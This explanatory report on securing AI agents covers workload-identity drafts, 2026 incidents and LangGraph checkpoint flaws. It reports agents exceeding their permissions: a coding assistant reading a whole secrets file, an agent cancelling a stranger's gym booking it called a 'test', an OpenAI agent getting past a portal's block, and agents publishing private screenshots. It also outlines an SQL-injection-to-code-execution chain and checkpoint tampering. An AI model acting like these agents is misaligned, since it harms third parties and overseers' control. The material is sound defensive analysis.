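At an IETF meeting in July 2026, most of the speakers recorded in the minutes supported adopting the proposal, but one objected that it conflated definitions, and another participant doubted that all agents are workloads. The WIMSE working group has since adopted it, and by 9 September a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced the individual draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The group will now work on the text, which may still change a great deal. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, adapts the proposal's model to platforms that run many agents for each customer, so that nobody has to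 register every new agent separately.

Turning a task into a list of permissions is outside the paper's scope. The agent is expected to do this in a planning stage before it requests access. If the invoice agent has already read a supplier's hidden instructions when it plans, it may request a transaction token for the wrong payment, and the token will be valid for exactly that payment.

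## Agents that exceeded their permission with no attacker involved

An agent can take the wrong action even when nobody has planted an instruction in what it reads. In the incidents below, all from 2026, each agent was working on a request from its own user or developer. Finding where the limit failed means separating what the person asked for, what the credential allowed, what the receiving system enforced and what the agent did. Most of the parties' explanations come from someone with a product to sell or a reputation to protect, so they call for some caution.

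### A file of secrets and a blocked connection

In November the security vendor NordLayer described two cases it had found with its monitoring product, AI Scout. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* gives the details. In one, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's written instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a configuration file. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

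The assistant needed one line of the file, but nothing prevented it from reading the rest. Over three weeks, it read the whole file in each of ten sessions, and each time the contents went to the outside company that runs the model. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs read at start-up) and exposed more passwords.

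The assistant then wrote that it had leaked secrets into the session, and recommended replacing them. The repetition has a simple cause, which is that every session started with the same project instructions, and these pointed to the same file. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer offers a less simple explanation, that agents don't retain rules between sessions, which may also have contributed. If the company had kept the GitLab token in a separate file or behind a credential broker, an assistant that didn't retain rules would have had much less to leak. TechRadar mentions no misuse of the passwords.

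In the other case, an employee wanted information from Confluence, where the company kept its internal documentation. The company's MCP connection appeared to block the assistant from those pages. The employee asked whether an API token would provide access instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

The employee suggested this workaround, so it is a weak example of an agent overstepping. A personal token normally carries the rights of the person who creates it, so using this one probably broke none of Confluence's access rules. It isn't clear whether the company meant to keep the pages from the assistant but blocked only one route to them, or had merely set up the connection badly.

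### The gym's booking system

In August, ABC News in Australia reported that a man it called Andrew had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent he ran with Anthropic's Claude, to get him a place in a morning class at his gym. The agent found that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed (accounts vary from weeks to months). Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* retells the story.

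Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, then told Andrew that it had "tested" this and that he was now third. When Andrew asked it to undo the cancellation, it replied that it could not restore the other member, who would have to rejoin the list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*.

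IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* explains that the gym's website displayed booking limits but its software did not enforce them. The software also did not check that a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking. Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that specialists compared this to broken object level authorisation, a common flaw in which a service does not check that the user may change the record named in a request.

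Andrew asked what was possible, and the agent answered by experimenting on a stranger's booking. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relates the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intention. Here the agent made little progress toward the objective, because removing the person in first place moved Andrew up only one place. It would have had to remove two more people to put him at the top.

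The story depends on Andrew's account and the messages from his agent. He works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious, and the booking software's maker told ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, according to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading developers usually refuse to behave this way, and said nobody had specified which model Andrew used. The story is plausible because the flaw is common and the quoted messages are specific, but nobody seems to have confirmed it independently.

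### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI has confirmed the main facts of the fourth case. On 19 June, Australian time, one of its agents was researching medical spending as part of a training exercise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a website where the agency Services Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

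The agent had no credential for the non-public part of this site. Australian officials said that the site blocked its request and that it then found a way around the block, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. According to OpenAI's notification email to the agency, the public reporting interface would carry out visitors' instructions without requiring an account or password, and the agent used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create and read back a small test file.

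OpenAI wrote that it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, and officials said the portal held only aggregated statistics. OpenAI explained that its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). This doesn't explain why the agent continued after the refusal.

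Neither organisation stopped the agent at the time. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It notified Services Australia on 10 September, through an inbox for tips from the public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

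### Permission for a task

The gym and Medicare systems lacked checks that they should have had. No such check is missing in OpenAI's example from the first section, in which an invoice agent tries to renew a document-signing subscription. If the renewal cost $1,200 a year, well within the agent's payment limit, each system would correctly perform the check it was built for, and the company would still end up with a contract that nobody authorised. OpenAI puts the renewal outside the task because signing a contract has legal consequences.

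Task-scoped authority also requires the company to record what a task includes when it starts the task. The record might allow the agent to pay invoice 3318 from a named supplier, up to $4,200, against a particular purchase order. The payments service refuses any payment that doesn't fit the record. The record doesn't cover the renewal, so the agent has to stop and request a new permission. OpenAI prefers that such permissions expire, because otherwise an exception granted in March would still apply in June.

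This is easy for a single invoice and much harder for a task such as "keep our suppliers paid". Renewing the subscription arguably belongs to that task, since the agent needs signed documents to pay anybody. Software can't settle this by comparing fields. A second model could judge whether an action fits the task, but OpenAI treats such reviews as advisory and warns against relying on them alone to prevent effects that must not happen automatically. The company therefore has to choose between giving the agent tasks narrow enough to check and letting it deal with the unexpected, which is much of the reason for using an agent.

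### How much the invoice agent could do

OpenAI suggests three measures for judging a deployment before anything goes wrong:

- The **reachable surface** is everything the agent can get at: the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
- The **effective blast radius** is the harm that remains possible once the company has enforced its controls.
- The **maximum completed effect** is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision.

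Suppose the invoice agent can read a mailbox with 30,000 messages, search all purchase orders and make payments from an account that holds $600,000. All of this is part of its reachable surface. The most money it could actually pay out depends on the rules the payments service enforces.

| Limits at the payments service | Most the agent can pay before another decision |
|---|---|
| Approval for any payment above $5,000 | $600,000, in 120 payments |
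| The same, and a manager must renew the agent's allowance after every $40,000 | $40,000, in 8 payments |
| Both, and each payment must match an unpaid order for goods received | $22,000, if that is the total of such orders |

The first row shows why a limit on each payment does little to control the total. Nobody has to make a decision between the first payment and the 120th, so a repeated mistake can empty the account.

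The third set of limits, in the last row, reduces the harm by more than the difference between $40,000 and $22,000. Under the second set, the $40,000 could go to the wrong people. Under the third, the company owes all of the $22,000 to the suppliers who receive it, provided the agent can't edit the orders or the bank details. The likely damage is then an early payment, or payment for goods that a clerk would have disputed. The third set also stops the $1,200 renewal because it has no matching order.

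None of these limits affects the mailbox. If it contains other suppliers' contracts, the agent can still read them and put them in an email. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Approval before sending can stop a bad message, but it can't undo the reading of sensitive records or prevent disclosure by another permitted path. An agent that can use a web browser might also renew the subscription on the vendor's own site with a stored card, bypassing the company's payment service.

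An estimate of what an agent can reach can be badly wrong when the agent uses systems that other people run. Andrew would have said that his agent could reach only his own bookings, but it could reach everybody's, because the gym's software let it cancel another person's booking. A user can't inspect the checks behind someone else's API, and the operator may not know that they are missing.

### Old flaws or a new kind of user

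These incidents can be read as ordinary access-control failures, which explains most of what happened at the gym and the Medicare portal. Web developers have known for decades that a service must check who owns a record before changing it, and must not execute what a visitor types. An amateur could have found either flaw. Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University told Information Age that AI "didn't create that vulnerability" at the gym but found it faster than a human would have. The shared secrets file is also a long-standing bad practice. On this reading, the remedy is to fix the systems, which would protect them from both people and agents.

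PixelLeak, a set of findings from the security vendor Glow, concerns private screenshots that coding agents made public. According to TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*, developers had asked the agents to prove that a visual change to some software worked. Reviewers expect screenshots from before and after such a change. People can attach these through GitHub's web page, but agents usually work through a command line, which offered no way to attach images in private repositories. The agents therefore put the images in public repositories and linked to them. Glow found more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 organisations, and some of the screenshots showed billing records.

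GitHub's access control worked correctly, since the private repositories stayed private and the developers were allowed to create public ones. One agent wrote that GitHub couldn't display images from a private repository to reviewers, "so I created a new public repo". Its explanation mentioned the privacy setting only as an obstacle to displaying the images. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports that 93% of the cases involved repositories under a developer's own username, where the company's security team was less likely to look. At one company, the agents added the workaround to a skill (a set of reusable instructions), and many of them then used it for every development task.

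People also contributed to this. In about a third of the affected organisations, developers were using gitshot, a small command-line tool for attaching screenshots. But a developer can usually see that uploading a billing screen to a public page is a bad idea, and many would have left out the picture or asked a colleague.

Access rules written for people rely on this sort of restraint more than their writers may realize. The gym enforced its limit on advance bookings only on its website, which was enough as long as nearly all members booked there. Few people would spend an evening studying a booking system to gain one place on a waiting list, and fewer still would cancel a stranger's reservation to see whether it worked. An agent can try such things in minutes with almost no effort, and it also reduces the effort for its user, as with the employee who wanted the Confluence pages.

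The frequency of such incidents is much less certain. The gym case is one unconfirmed story, so it can't support the conclusion in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) that AIs will find and exploit any vulnerability in anything. Incidents also reach the news only when an agent has found a way through, so runs in which an agent accepted a refusal go unreported. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) connects the gym case to a series of laboratory tests in which agents used hacking and deception, but tests are often designed to provoke such conduct. Andrew Kay of the security firm Illumio told Information Age that the developers' disclosures also served as effective marketing.

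Even if only one run in a hundred million ended like the Medicare case, a billion runs would produce about ten such cases. Overly broad access makes each one more serious, and Help Net Security reports that agents in the 1Password survey accessed roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved.

The first reading is right about what the gym and Services Australia should fix, but it doesn't help with the screenshots or the subscription, because every access check in those cases worked correctly. For those, a company has to limit the agent to its task and block the outcome itself, not just one way of reaching it. A rule that no image from a private project may leave the company's own storage would have prevented the uploads. Blocking a single upload command would probably have led the agents to look for another.

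### What a person's approval can stop

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a person review and approve what agents do, particularly when they deal with outside services or affect other users. In the gym case, this would probably have prevented the cancellation. Andrew was alarmed when he learned of it, which suggests that he would have refused if the agent had asked.

But Andrew would have needed to understand the request. A prompt to approve a call to the booking API, with a reservation number, looks like part of booking a class. OpenAI advises companies to show the reviewer the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. Following that advice, Andrew's prompt should say that the agent is about to cancel another member's reservation and may be unable to restore it.

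Human approval looks less promising in the other cases. The engineer would probably have approved reading the configuration file, since the project's own instructions pointed there, and the danger was in lines the assistant didn't need. The employee who wanted the Confluence pages had suggested the new token and would certainly have approved it, but that decision belonged to whoever was responsible for the block. At OpenAI, nobody could have approved individual steps across billions of runs, so the safeguard would have had to be a limit on what the agents could send to outside sites.

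Approval also fails when people stop reading the prompts. According to Cybernews, developers may no longer check each command carefully after too many interruptions from Claude Code. Settings files that Apiiro found on GitHub show that many developers choose "Yes, and don't ask again", but a developer may sensibly choose this after reading a harmless command once. It is plausible, and widely believed, that people approve without reading, but Apiiro's figures can't show how often they do, because Apiiro counted files and secrets and did not measure how many prompts people read or how many harmful ones they approved.

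A company can at least control how many requests the manager gets. If the invoice agent makes 200 payments a week and she spends 30 seconds on each, approvals take her 100 minutes, nearly all of it on correct payments. If she reviews only the 12 payments above $5,000, she can spend two minutes on each and finish in 24 minutes, but she never sees the $1,200 renewal. A better rule would also send her any payment, whatever the amount, that has no purchase order or goes to a new supplier or a changed bank account. Her approval should apply only to the payment she saw, and the harness has to protect its record of her answer from later changes.

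## LangGraph: tampering with an agent's saved workflow state

A harness that waits over a weekend for a manager's approval has to store her answer, and everything else it needs to continue, outside the running program. LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents, does this with components called checkpointers. In June 2026 the security vendor Check Point described how an attacker could have used flaws in the checkpointers to run code on a company's server. The maintainers had already fixed the flaws, but patches don't prevent an attacker who can edit the saved record from causing a wrong payment without running any code.

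### What a checkpoint holds

A LangGraph program is a graph of nodes, each of which does one step of the work. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers* documentation for LangGraph, a checkpoint is a snapshot of the program's data at one point in the run. It also contains the names of the nodes to run next, any question waiting for a person's answer, a step number and a reference to the previous checkpoint. Checkpoints from the same task share a thread ID, which LangGraph uses to find them.

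Suppose the invoice agent runs on LangGraph and has four nodes: read the invoice, match it to a purchase order, ask the manager, and pay. It receives a $7,500 invoice, which is above the approval limit. LangGraph saves a checkpoint at the start, another when the input arrives, and one after each node. Over the weekend, the latest checkpoint contains the supplier, the bank account, the amount, the matched order and the question for the manager.

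A setting controls when LangGraph makes these writes. It can save only when the run stops, or in the background while the next node runs. In the strictest setting, according to LangChain's *Durable execution*, the Python version finishes each write before it starts the next node. The documentation for the JavaScript version warns that the next node may start earlier. A crash before the write finishes can then leave no record of a payment the agent made.

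LangGraph reads a checkpoint when somebody sends a new message in the thread, when the program retries after an error, and when the manager answers. Developers can also replay an old checkpoint to find a fault, and an application can list a thread's history. A resumed node starts again from its beginning, not from the line where it stopped. If a developer had put the payment and a later question to the manager in the same node, the manager's answer would make the agent pay again.

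### From a history search to code on the server

The history function accepts a filter, for example to find only the checkpoints in which the field "user_id" is "alice". As Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, explains, the checkpointer for the SQLite database handled the two halves of this filter differently. It passed the value, "alice", safely as a parameter but pasted the field name straight into the text of the query, so anyone who could choose the field name could add SQL. This flaw is CVE-2025-67644, and the attack used it as follows:

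1. The attacker sends a history request with SQL in the field name.
2. The added SQL puts an invented row into the results of the query. The row never enters the database itself.
3. LangGraph takes the row for a saved checkpoint and loads it.
4. While loading it, LangGraph calls a function that the attacker named in the row.

The last step relies on another flaw, CVE-2026-28277. A database stores a checkpoint as a string of bytes, and LangGraph has to rebuild the program's objects from it. In LangGraph's version of the msgpack format, the stored data could specify a Python module, a function in that module and an argument, and the loader would call the function with that argument. This is convenient for rebuilding a date or a custom record, but the data could also specify a function that runs operating system commands.

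CVE-2025-64439 was an earlier problem with checkpoints saved as JSON, which version 3.0 of the checkpoint package fixed, according to GitLab. Some summaries mistakenly name it as the second flaw in the chain.

According to Check Point, an intruder on such a server could take the keys for the language model, past conversations and customer data, and could reach the internal network. The invoice agent's payment token would also be at risk, because the harness hides it from the model but not from someone who runs code inside the harness.

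### Who was exposed

The attack required a company to host LangGraph itself, use the SQLite checkpointer, and let users search the history with field names of their choice. Many applications have no reason to offer such a search, so LangGraph's 50 million monthly downloads are a poor measure of how many servers were vulnerable. LangChain's managed service was unaffected because it uses PostgreSQL, and its customers can't substitute another checkpointer. Check Point also warns that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication. Unless the company adds some, anyone who can reach the server can send requests.

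The maintainers rated the danger lower than Check Point did. In their GitHub advisory on the SQL flaw, *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025), they argue that users who can choose field names probably already have legitimate access to the database. This is a fair argument about reading checkpoints, although the maintainers concede that the flaw could still bypass rules that separate users' data. The argument is weaker for code execution, because permission to search a history doesn't normally include permission to run programs on the server.

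GitHub's advisory on the loading flaw, *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), calls it a "post-exploitation" issue because an attacker must first be able to write to the checkpoint store. Porat's attack didn't need that access, because the invented row came from the query. But the advisory appeared in March 2026, three months after the fix for the SQL flaw, so an attacker would realistically have needed write access to target anyone who had installed that fix. The maintainers knew of no exploitation. The American cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded none in an assessment attached to MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277*, but it rated the potential technical impact as total.

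The third flaw, CVE-2026-27022, affects the checkpointer for Redis, another database. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) describes a similar mistake that lets an attacker alter a search and bypass access controls. Check Point's summary lists Redis users among those exposed to the whole attack, but Porat demonstrates code execution only with SQLite.

Porat reported all three flaws on 19 November 2025.

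| Flaw | Fixed version | Release |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in the SQLite checkpointer | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 | 10 December 2025 |
| Query injection in the Redis checkpointer | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 | 20 February 2026 |
| Unsafe loading of checkpoints | langgraph 1.0.10, with langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1 | 5 March 2026 |

The fix for unsafe loading is incomplete unless the company also turns on strict mode. LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules* states that, by default, LangGraph logs a warning about an unregistered type of object and then loads it anyway, so an attacker's command can still run. In strict mode, LangGraph loads only types on a safe list. The package's page on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, recommends this mode for new applications. The company also needs more than the three updates, because in July 2026 PyPA's *LangGraph Checkpoint*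 (2026) recorded another way for someone with write access to run code, this time through JSON checkpoints.

### Four changes to a saved payment

Suppose the company has installed every update and switched on strict mode. The saved state is still a row in a database, and the harness acts on it when it resumes. Database administrators can edit that row, and so can a thief with the database password or another program that shares the database. For the $7,500 invoice, any of these changes would be enough:

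| Change to the saved state | What the agent does on resuming |
|---|---|
| Set "approved" from "no" to "yes" | Pays $7,500 that no manager approved |
| Put back the checkpoint from just before the payment | Pays the same invoice again |
| Mark the order check as finished before it has run | Pays without comparing the invoice with the order |
| Raise the amount to $75,000 after the manager has approved $7,500 | Pays $75,000 on the strength of her approval |

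An approval added through LangGraph's own editing function would leave a trace, because the function creates a new checkpoint labelled as an update and keeps the original. Someone who edits the database row directly overwrites the original and creates no labelled checkpoint.

The payment is made twice because LangGraph's replay skips the nodes before the chosen checkpoint and runs all the later ones again, including their API requests. Replay also repeats any request for human input that comes after the checkpoint, so the attacker has to choose a checkpoint saved after the manager's approval. A company can also pay twice without an attacker, if a developer replays a live thread to investigate a fault.

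An attacker can skip a step by changing the record of what has already run. LangGraph stores version numbers that show which data each node has seen and, according to LangChain, uses them to determine which nodes to run next. Using the editing function is easier, because the caller can make LangGraph treat an update as the output of a chosen node. A company should therefore restrict access to that function as tightly as access to the database.

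The altered amount is probably the hardest to investigate afterwards, because the manager did approve a payment. If the log contains only "approved: yes" next to $75,000, it will look as if she approved that sum. The approval record should include the amount, supplier and bank account she saw.

The payments service from the previous section would stop some of these attacks. If it accepts only payments that match an unpaid order, it would refuse the $75,000 payment and the repeated one. It would also perform the order check that the attacker skipped. But if it relies on the harness to report whether a manager approved, it would still make the unapproved payment, because the order is genuine and unpaid.

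### State tampering, injection and poisoned memory

Prompt injection and memory poisoning both work through the model. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false content in what an agent stores and later reads back as knowledge. For example, a false note that a supplier has changed banks could mislead the agent about every later invoice from that supplier. LangGraph keeps such notes separate from workflow state. LangChain distinguishes checkpointers, which save one thread's progress, from stores, which hold facts and preferences that many threads can use.

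If someone changes the "approved" field in the saved state, ordinary code reads the new value, and the model may play no part in the decision. As with Drift's stolen tokens, a model more resistant to manipulation wouldn't help. A filter wouldn't help either, because the only new text is the word "yes".

The categories overlap in practice. A checkpoint often includes the conversation so far, so someone with write access can plant an instruction in an old message, and the model will read it when the task resumes. A deceived agent can also damage its own memory and settings, which *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) classes as persistent state corruption. The protection a company needs depends on whether an outsider changed the record or the agent wrote it wrongly.

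### A chain of tags

The harness can detect an outsider's changes by attaching a tag to each checkpoint. It computes the tag with HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), a standard function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can check the code, but nobody without it can produce the right code for a different message. For checkpoint number *n*, the harness computes

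tag_n = HMAC(key, thread id, n, hash of state_n, tag_(n−1)).

The hash is a short fingerprint of the saved state, and it changes if any part of that state changes. The previous tag links each checkpoint to the one before it, and the first checkpoint uses a fixed starting value instead.

Suppose the $7,500 invoice has thread ID 88. Checkpoint 1 records the invoice, checkpoint 2 the matched order, checkpoint 3 the manager's approval and checkpoint 4 the completed payment. While the agent waits for the manager, an attacker changes "approved" to "yes" in checkpoint 2. The hash of that state no longer matches tag 2, and the attacker can't compute a new tag without the key. When the harness resumes, it recomputes the tag, finds the mismatch and stops.

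| Change | Does the chain reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Edited approval, amount or next step | Yes, because the hash changes |
| Approved checkpoint copied from another invoice | Yes, because the thread ID differs |
| Checkpoint removed from the middle | Yes, because the next tag depends on the missing one |
| Newest checkpoint removed | Only if the harness can look up the latest *n* elsewhere |
| False entry that the agent wrote | No |

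For this to work, the harness has to mark where each input to the hash ends, because otherwise thread 8 at step 83 and thread 88 at step 3 both produce "883". The hash also has to cover everything the harness acts on. In LangGraph that includes the results of individual nodes, which it saves in a separate table and reuses after a failure. If the tag covered only the full checkpoints, an attacker could edit that table instead.

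The harness must also check the tag on the raw bytes before it loads them. If LangGraph had done this for history requests, the fake row in Porat's attack would have failed at step 3. The key must be stored where the database's users can't read it. An intruder who already runs code in the harness can still use the key to tag any data, so the tags don't replace the updates.

LangChain's *EncryptedSerializer* lets a company encrypt its checkpoints so that somebody who copies the database can't read them. But encrypting each checkpoint separately doesn't stop an attacker from putting an old one back, because it still decrypts correctly.

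### Why rollback needs a second record

Suppose an attacker deletes checkpoint 4 after the agent has paid an invoice. Checkpoints 1 to 3 are genuine and their tags are correct, so nothing in the remaining chain shows that a later checkpoint existed. The harness resumes from checkpoint 3, where the invoice is approved but not yet paid, and pays it again.

The harness therefore needs to keep the latest number where the attacker can't change it, for instance in a small service that only lets the number go up. If that service has recorded 4 for thread 88 and the database ends at 3, somebody has removed a checkpoint. Storing the latest tag as well is safer, because the number alone doesn't always identify the current checkpoint. LangGraph lets developers branch off from an old checkpoint, so a thread can have two valid checkpoints numbered 4.

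This protection also blocks legitimate rollbacks. If the database fails and the company restores last night's backup, the harness will not resume any thread that has advanced since that backup was made. For payments that is the right result, but somebody has to work out what the agent did after the backup. Developers can no longer replay live threads at will. The harness could allow a deliberate replay by recording it as a new step, with the name of the person who authorised it.

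### False entries with valid tags

Suppose a supplier claims in an email that the manager has already approved the invoice by phone, and the model treats the claim as true. The agent records "approved: yes". The harness hashes this state and computes a correct tag with the real key. Every later check succeeds, because the tag proves only that the harness saved the entry and that nobody has changed it since, not that the entry was true.

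Keeping the model from writing the entry prevents this. Only the code that receives the manager's answer should be able to set the field, and only after she has signed in. The approval system can also sign a statement of what she approved, using a key that the agent's harness doesn't have. Rajagopalan and Rao's design, discussed in a later section, applies such signatures to a whole workflow.

### Preventing a second payment

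Tags detect a repeated payment only if the database has lost or changed a checkpoint. They don't help when the server crashes after paying but before saving a checkpoint, because the harness then resumes from a genuine checkpoint that has no record of the payment and pays again.

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Reading a purchase order is idempotent, but making a payment normally isn't. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the client sends with the request. The payments service stores the key, and if it receives the same one again, it returns the original result without paying again. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends deriving the key from the operation's inputs, so that a retry produces the same one. A random key wouldn't prevent a second payment if the harness generated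 a new one on each run.

The choice of inputs to the key matters more when somebody may tamper with them. If the key depends on the amount, an attacker who replays the payment with a different amount gets a new key, and the service treats it as a new payment. For the invoice agent, a key made from the supplier and the invoice number is better, provided the service refuses a repeated key with a different amount. If a supplier agrees to instalments, the key also needs the instalment number. An attacker could still alter the invoice number in the saved state, but the payment would then have to match another unpaid order.

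Frameworks have their own protection against repeated actions. LangChain advises developers to wrap each API call in a "task", whose saved result LangGraph reuses when a run resumes. Amazon's tools for long-running programs rerun an interrupted step by default. For effects such as charging a card, Amazon recommends a setting that starts the step at most once. The agent then doesn't repeat the payment after a crash, but it may never have made the payment, so somebody has to check with the payments service.

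These features are useful against accidents, but they all depend on the framework's saved record of completed steps. An attacker who can delete that record can make a step run again. An idempotency key still works after the record is deleted because the payments service keeps its own list of keys.

### Checking permission again at the moment of payment

An idempotency key doesn't stop an unauthorised payment from going through the first time. To prevent that, the payments service needs to check the authorisation when the request arrives, without relying on the checkpoint. It can query the approval system to confirm that the manager approved this invoice, for this amount, to this bank account. Changing the "approved" field then has no effect, because the approval system has no matching entry. The $75,000 payment fails because the manager approved $7,500.

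This check is also useful when nobody has tampered with anything. Between Friday and Monday, the company might cancel the order or learn that a thief has been controlling the supplier's mailbox. The manager's saved approval was correct at the time, but she would no longer give it. OpenAI's advice that permissions should expire addresses the same problem. If the approval lapsed after three days, the agent would have to ask again.

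With these measures in place, the checkpoint mostly determines where the agent resumes, while other systems control what it may do. The payments service must be able to check the company's approval records. An outside provider may not support this, in which case the company would have to put its own service between the agent and the provider and give only that service the payment credential.

### Agents that corrupt their own files

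Some agents, including OpenClaw from the gym case, keep their state in ordinary files on the user's computer. Such an agent needs permission to update its own memory during normal work, so an attacker who hijacks it can use that permission to plant false memories or change its instructions. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the operating system's existing defences can prevent, detect or repair such tampering.

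They classified attacks by four features:

- the target, which can be the agent's memory, its instructions or its configuration
- the method, which can be to change content, add it, delete it or make the file unreadable
- the size of the change, from a whole file down to four bytes or less
- the timing, from a single write to a slow series of small ones

The experiments covered only single writes. The researchers used a simplified agent modelled on OpenClaw and collected 55 malicious runs. In 35 of them, planted content led the model to make a lasting change, and in the other 20 the researchers made the change directly with the agent's permissions. For comparison, they recorded harmless work in coding, research, system operations and general assistance.

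Making the memory file read-only stopped the agent from writing to it, but the agent could still delete or replace it. Three stronger controls blocked all six ways of changing the file that the researchers tried: a Linux setting that makes a file unchangeable, and the access-control systems AppArmor and Landlock. All three also blocked an update that the operator had approved, because they couldn't distinguish it from tampering when the same agent was writing to the same file in the same way.

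Detectors had a similar difficulty:

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changed files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Actions that match preset rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| CART | Learned patterns in individual writes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged all 32 harmless runs in which the agent updated its own state and none of the 28 in which it didn't, so it was in effect detecting that a file had changed. STIDE caught every attack, but that means very little because it flagged nearly every run. CART, a small trained classifier, raised far fewer false alarms, but it caught only 15 of the 55 attacks because it could classify only 23 of them. The 60 harmless runs came from only 20 scenarios, so the exact rates are uncertain, but AIDE and STIDE are so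 far from being usable alarms that this uncertainty matters little.

In every case the researchers compared, the logs showed which program had changed which file. They showed the same information for harmless changes, so they would help an investigator but couldn't be used alone to detect tampering.

Backups worked best, and the researchers restored the agent's state after every attack they tried when a separate account held them. An attack could delete backups kept under the agent's own account. Restoring a backup also discards whatever the agent legitimately learned after it was made. Someone has to know which backup predates the attack, which may be difficult if a false memory went unnoticed for a month.

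Chen and colleagues tested general-purpose defences that mostly look at files and system calls, not at what the agent writes or why. They suggest routing updates through a trusted program, allowing them only during a set phase of the work, or giving different kinds of state different permissions. Separate permissions suit the invoice agent well because it never has a legitimate reason to write the manager's approval. The company can therefore keep approvals under an account the agent can't use. The agent's notes about suppliers are harder to protect, because writing them is part of its job.

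## How OWASP, MITRE and governments classify the risks

A company that runs an invoice agent has to deal with hidden instructions, stolen tokens, borrowed identities, hostile servers and altered checkpoints. Several organisations publish schemes for classifying these risks, which security teams use to plan tests and write policies. The schemes classify different things. OWASP, the software security foundation, lists weaknesses in a given kind of software. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, and guidance from five governments sorts risks by where they come from.

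### Three lists from OWASP

The 2023 edition of OWASP's API Security Top 10 covers flaws in APIs, regardless of what calls them. A public call for data brought in too little for a statistical ranking, so the order rests largely on expert judgement. The first entry is broken object level authorisation, the flaw that specialists saw in the gym's booking system. Another is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a program to fetch an address the attacker chose. A malicious MCP server can do this to a client that runs in a company's cloud.

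The tenth entry, unsafe consumption of APIs, concerns the program that makes the call. Developers tend to check what users type but trust what a well-known company's API returns. An attacker who compromises that company, or just stores text with it, can then send harmful data to their programs through the API. A conventional program might pass a harmful value to its database or follow a redirect to the wrong site. An agent's model might also follow instructions in the returned text, such as those in the memo line of a payment record.

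OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed over more than a year, and a review board included people from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Many of the firms that praised the list in OWASP's announcement sell protection for agents, so they benefit when buyers worry about the risks it lists. The definitions below follow *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* by Microsoft, whose security staff helped review the list.

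| Code | Entry | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Planted instructions or content redirect the agent's goals or plans |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, for example in a harmful combination of calls |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Somebody exploits delegated trust, inherited credentials or a chain of roles |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker compromises a third-party agent, tool, registry or update |
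| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or starts does something nobody intended |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Somebody corrupts stored material that the agent later relies on |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Somebody forges, intercepts or alters messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through agents, tools and workflows |
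| ASI09 | Human–agent trust exploitation | Somebody abuses a user's trust to get an unsafe approval or sensitive data |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent drifts, or an attacker takes it over, and it does harm beyond its intended scope |

The invoice agent example helps distinguish some similar entries. A supplier's email that redirects this morning's payments is a goal hijack. The previous section's false note about a supplier's bank is memory poisoning, because the agent relies on it for later invoices. An agent that pays an 8,000-dollar invoice in two halves misuses a tool it is allowed to use. A clerk who gets a payment made through the agent's account abuses the agent's privileges.

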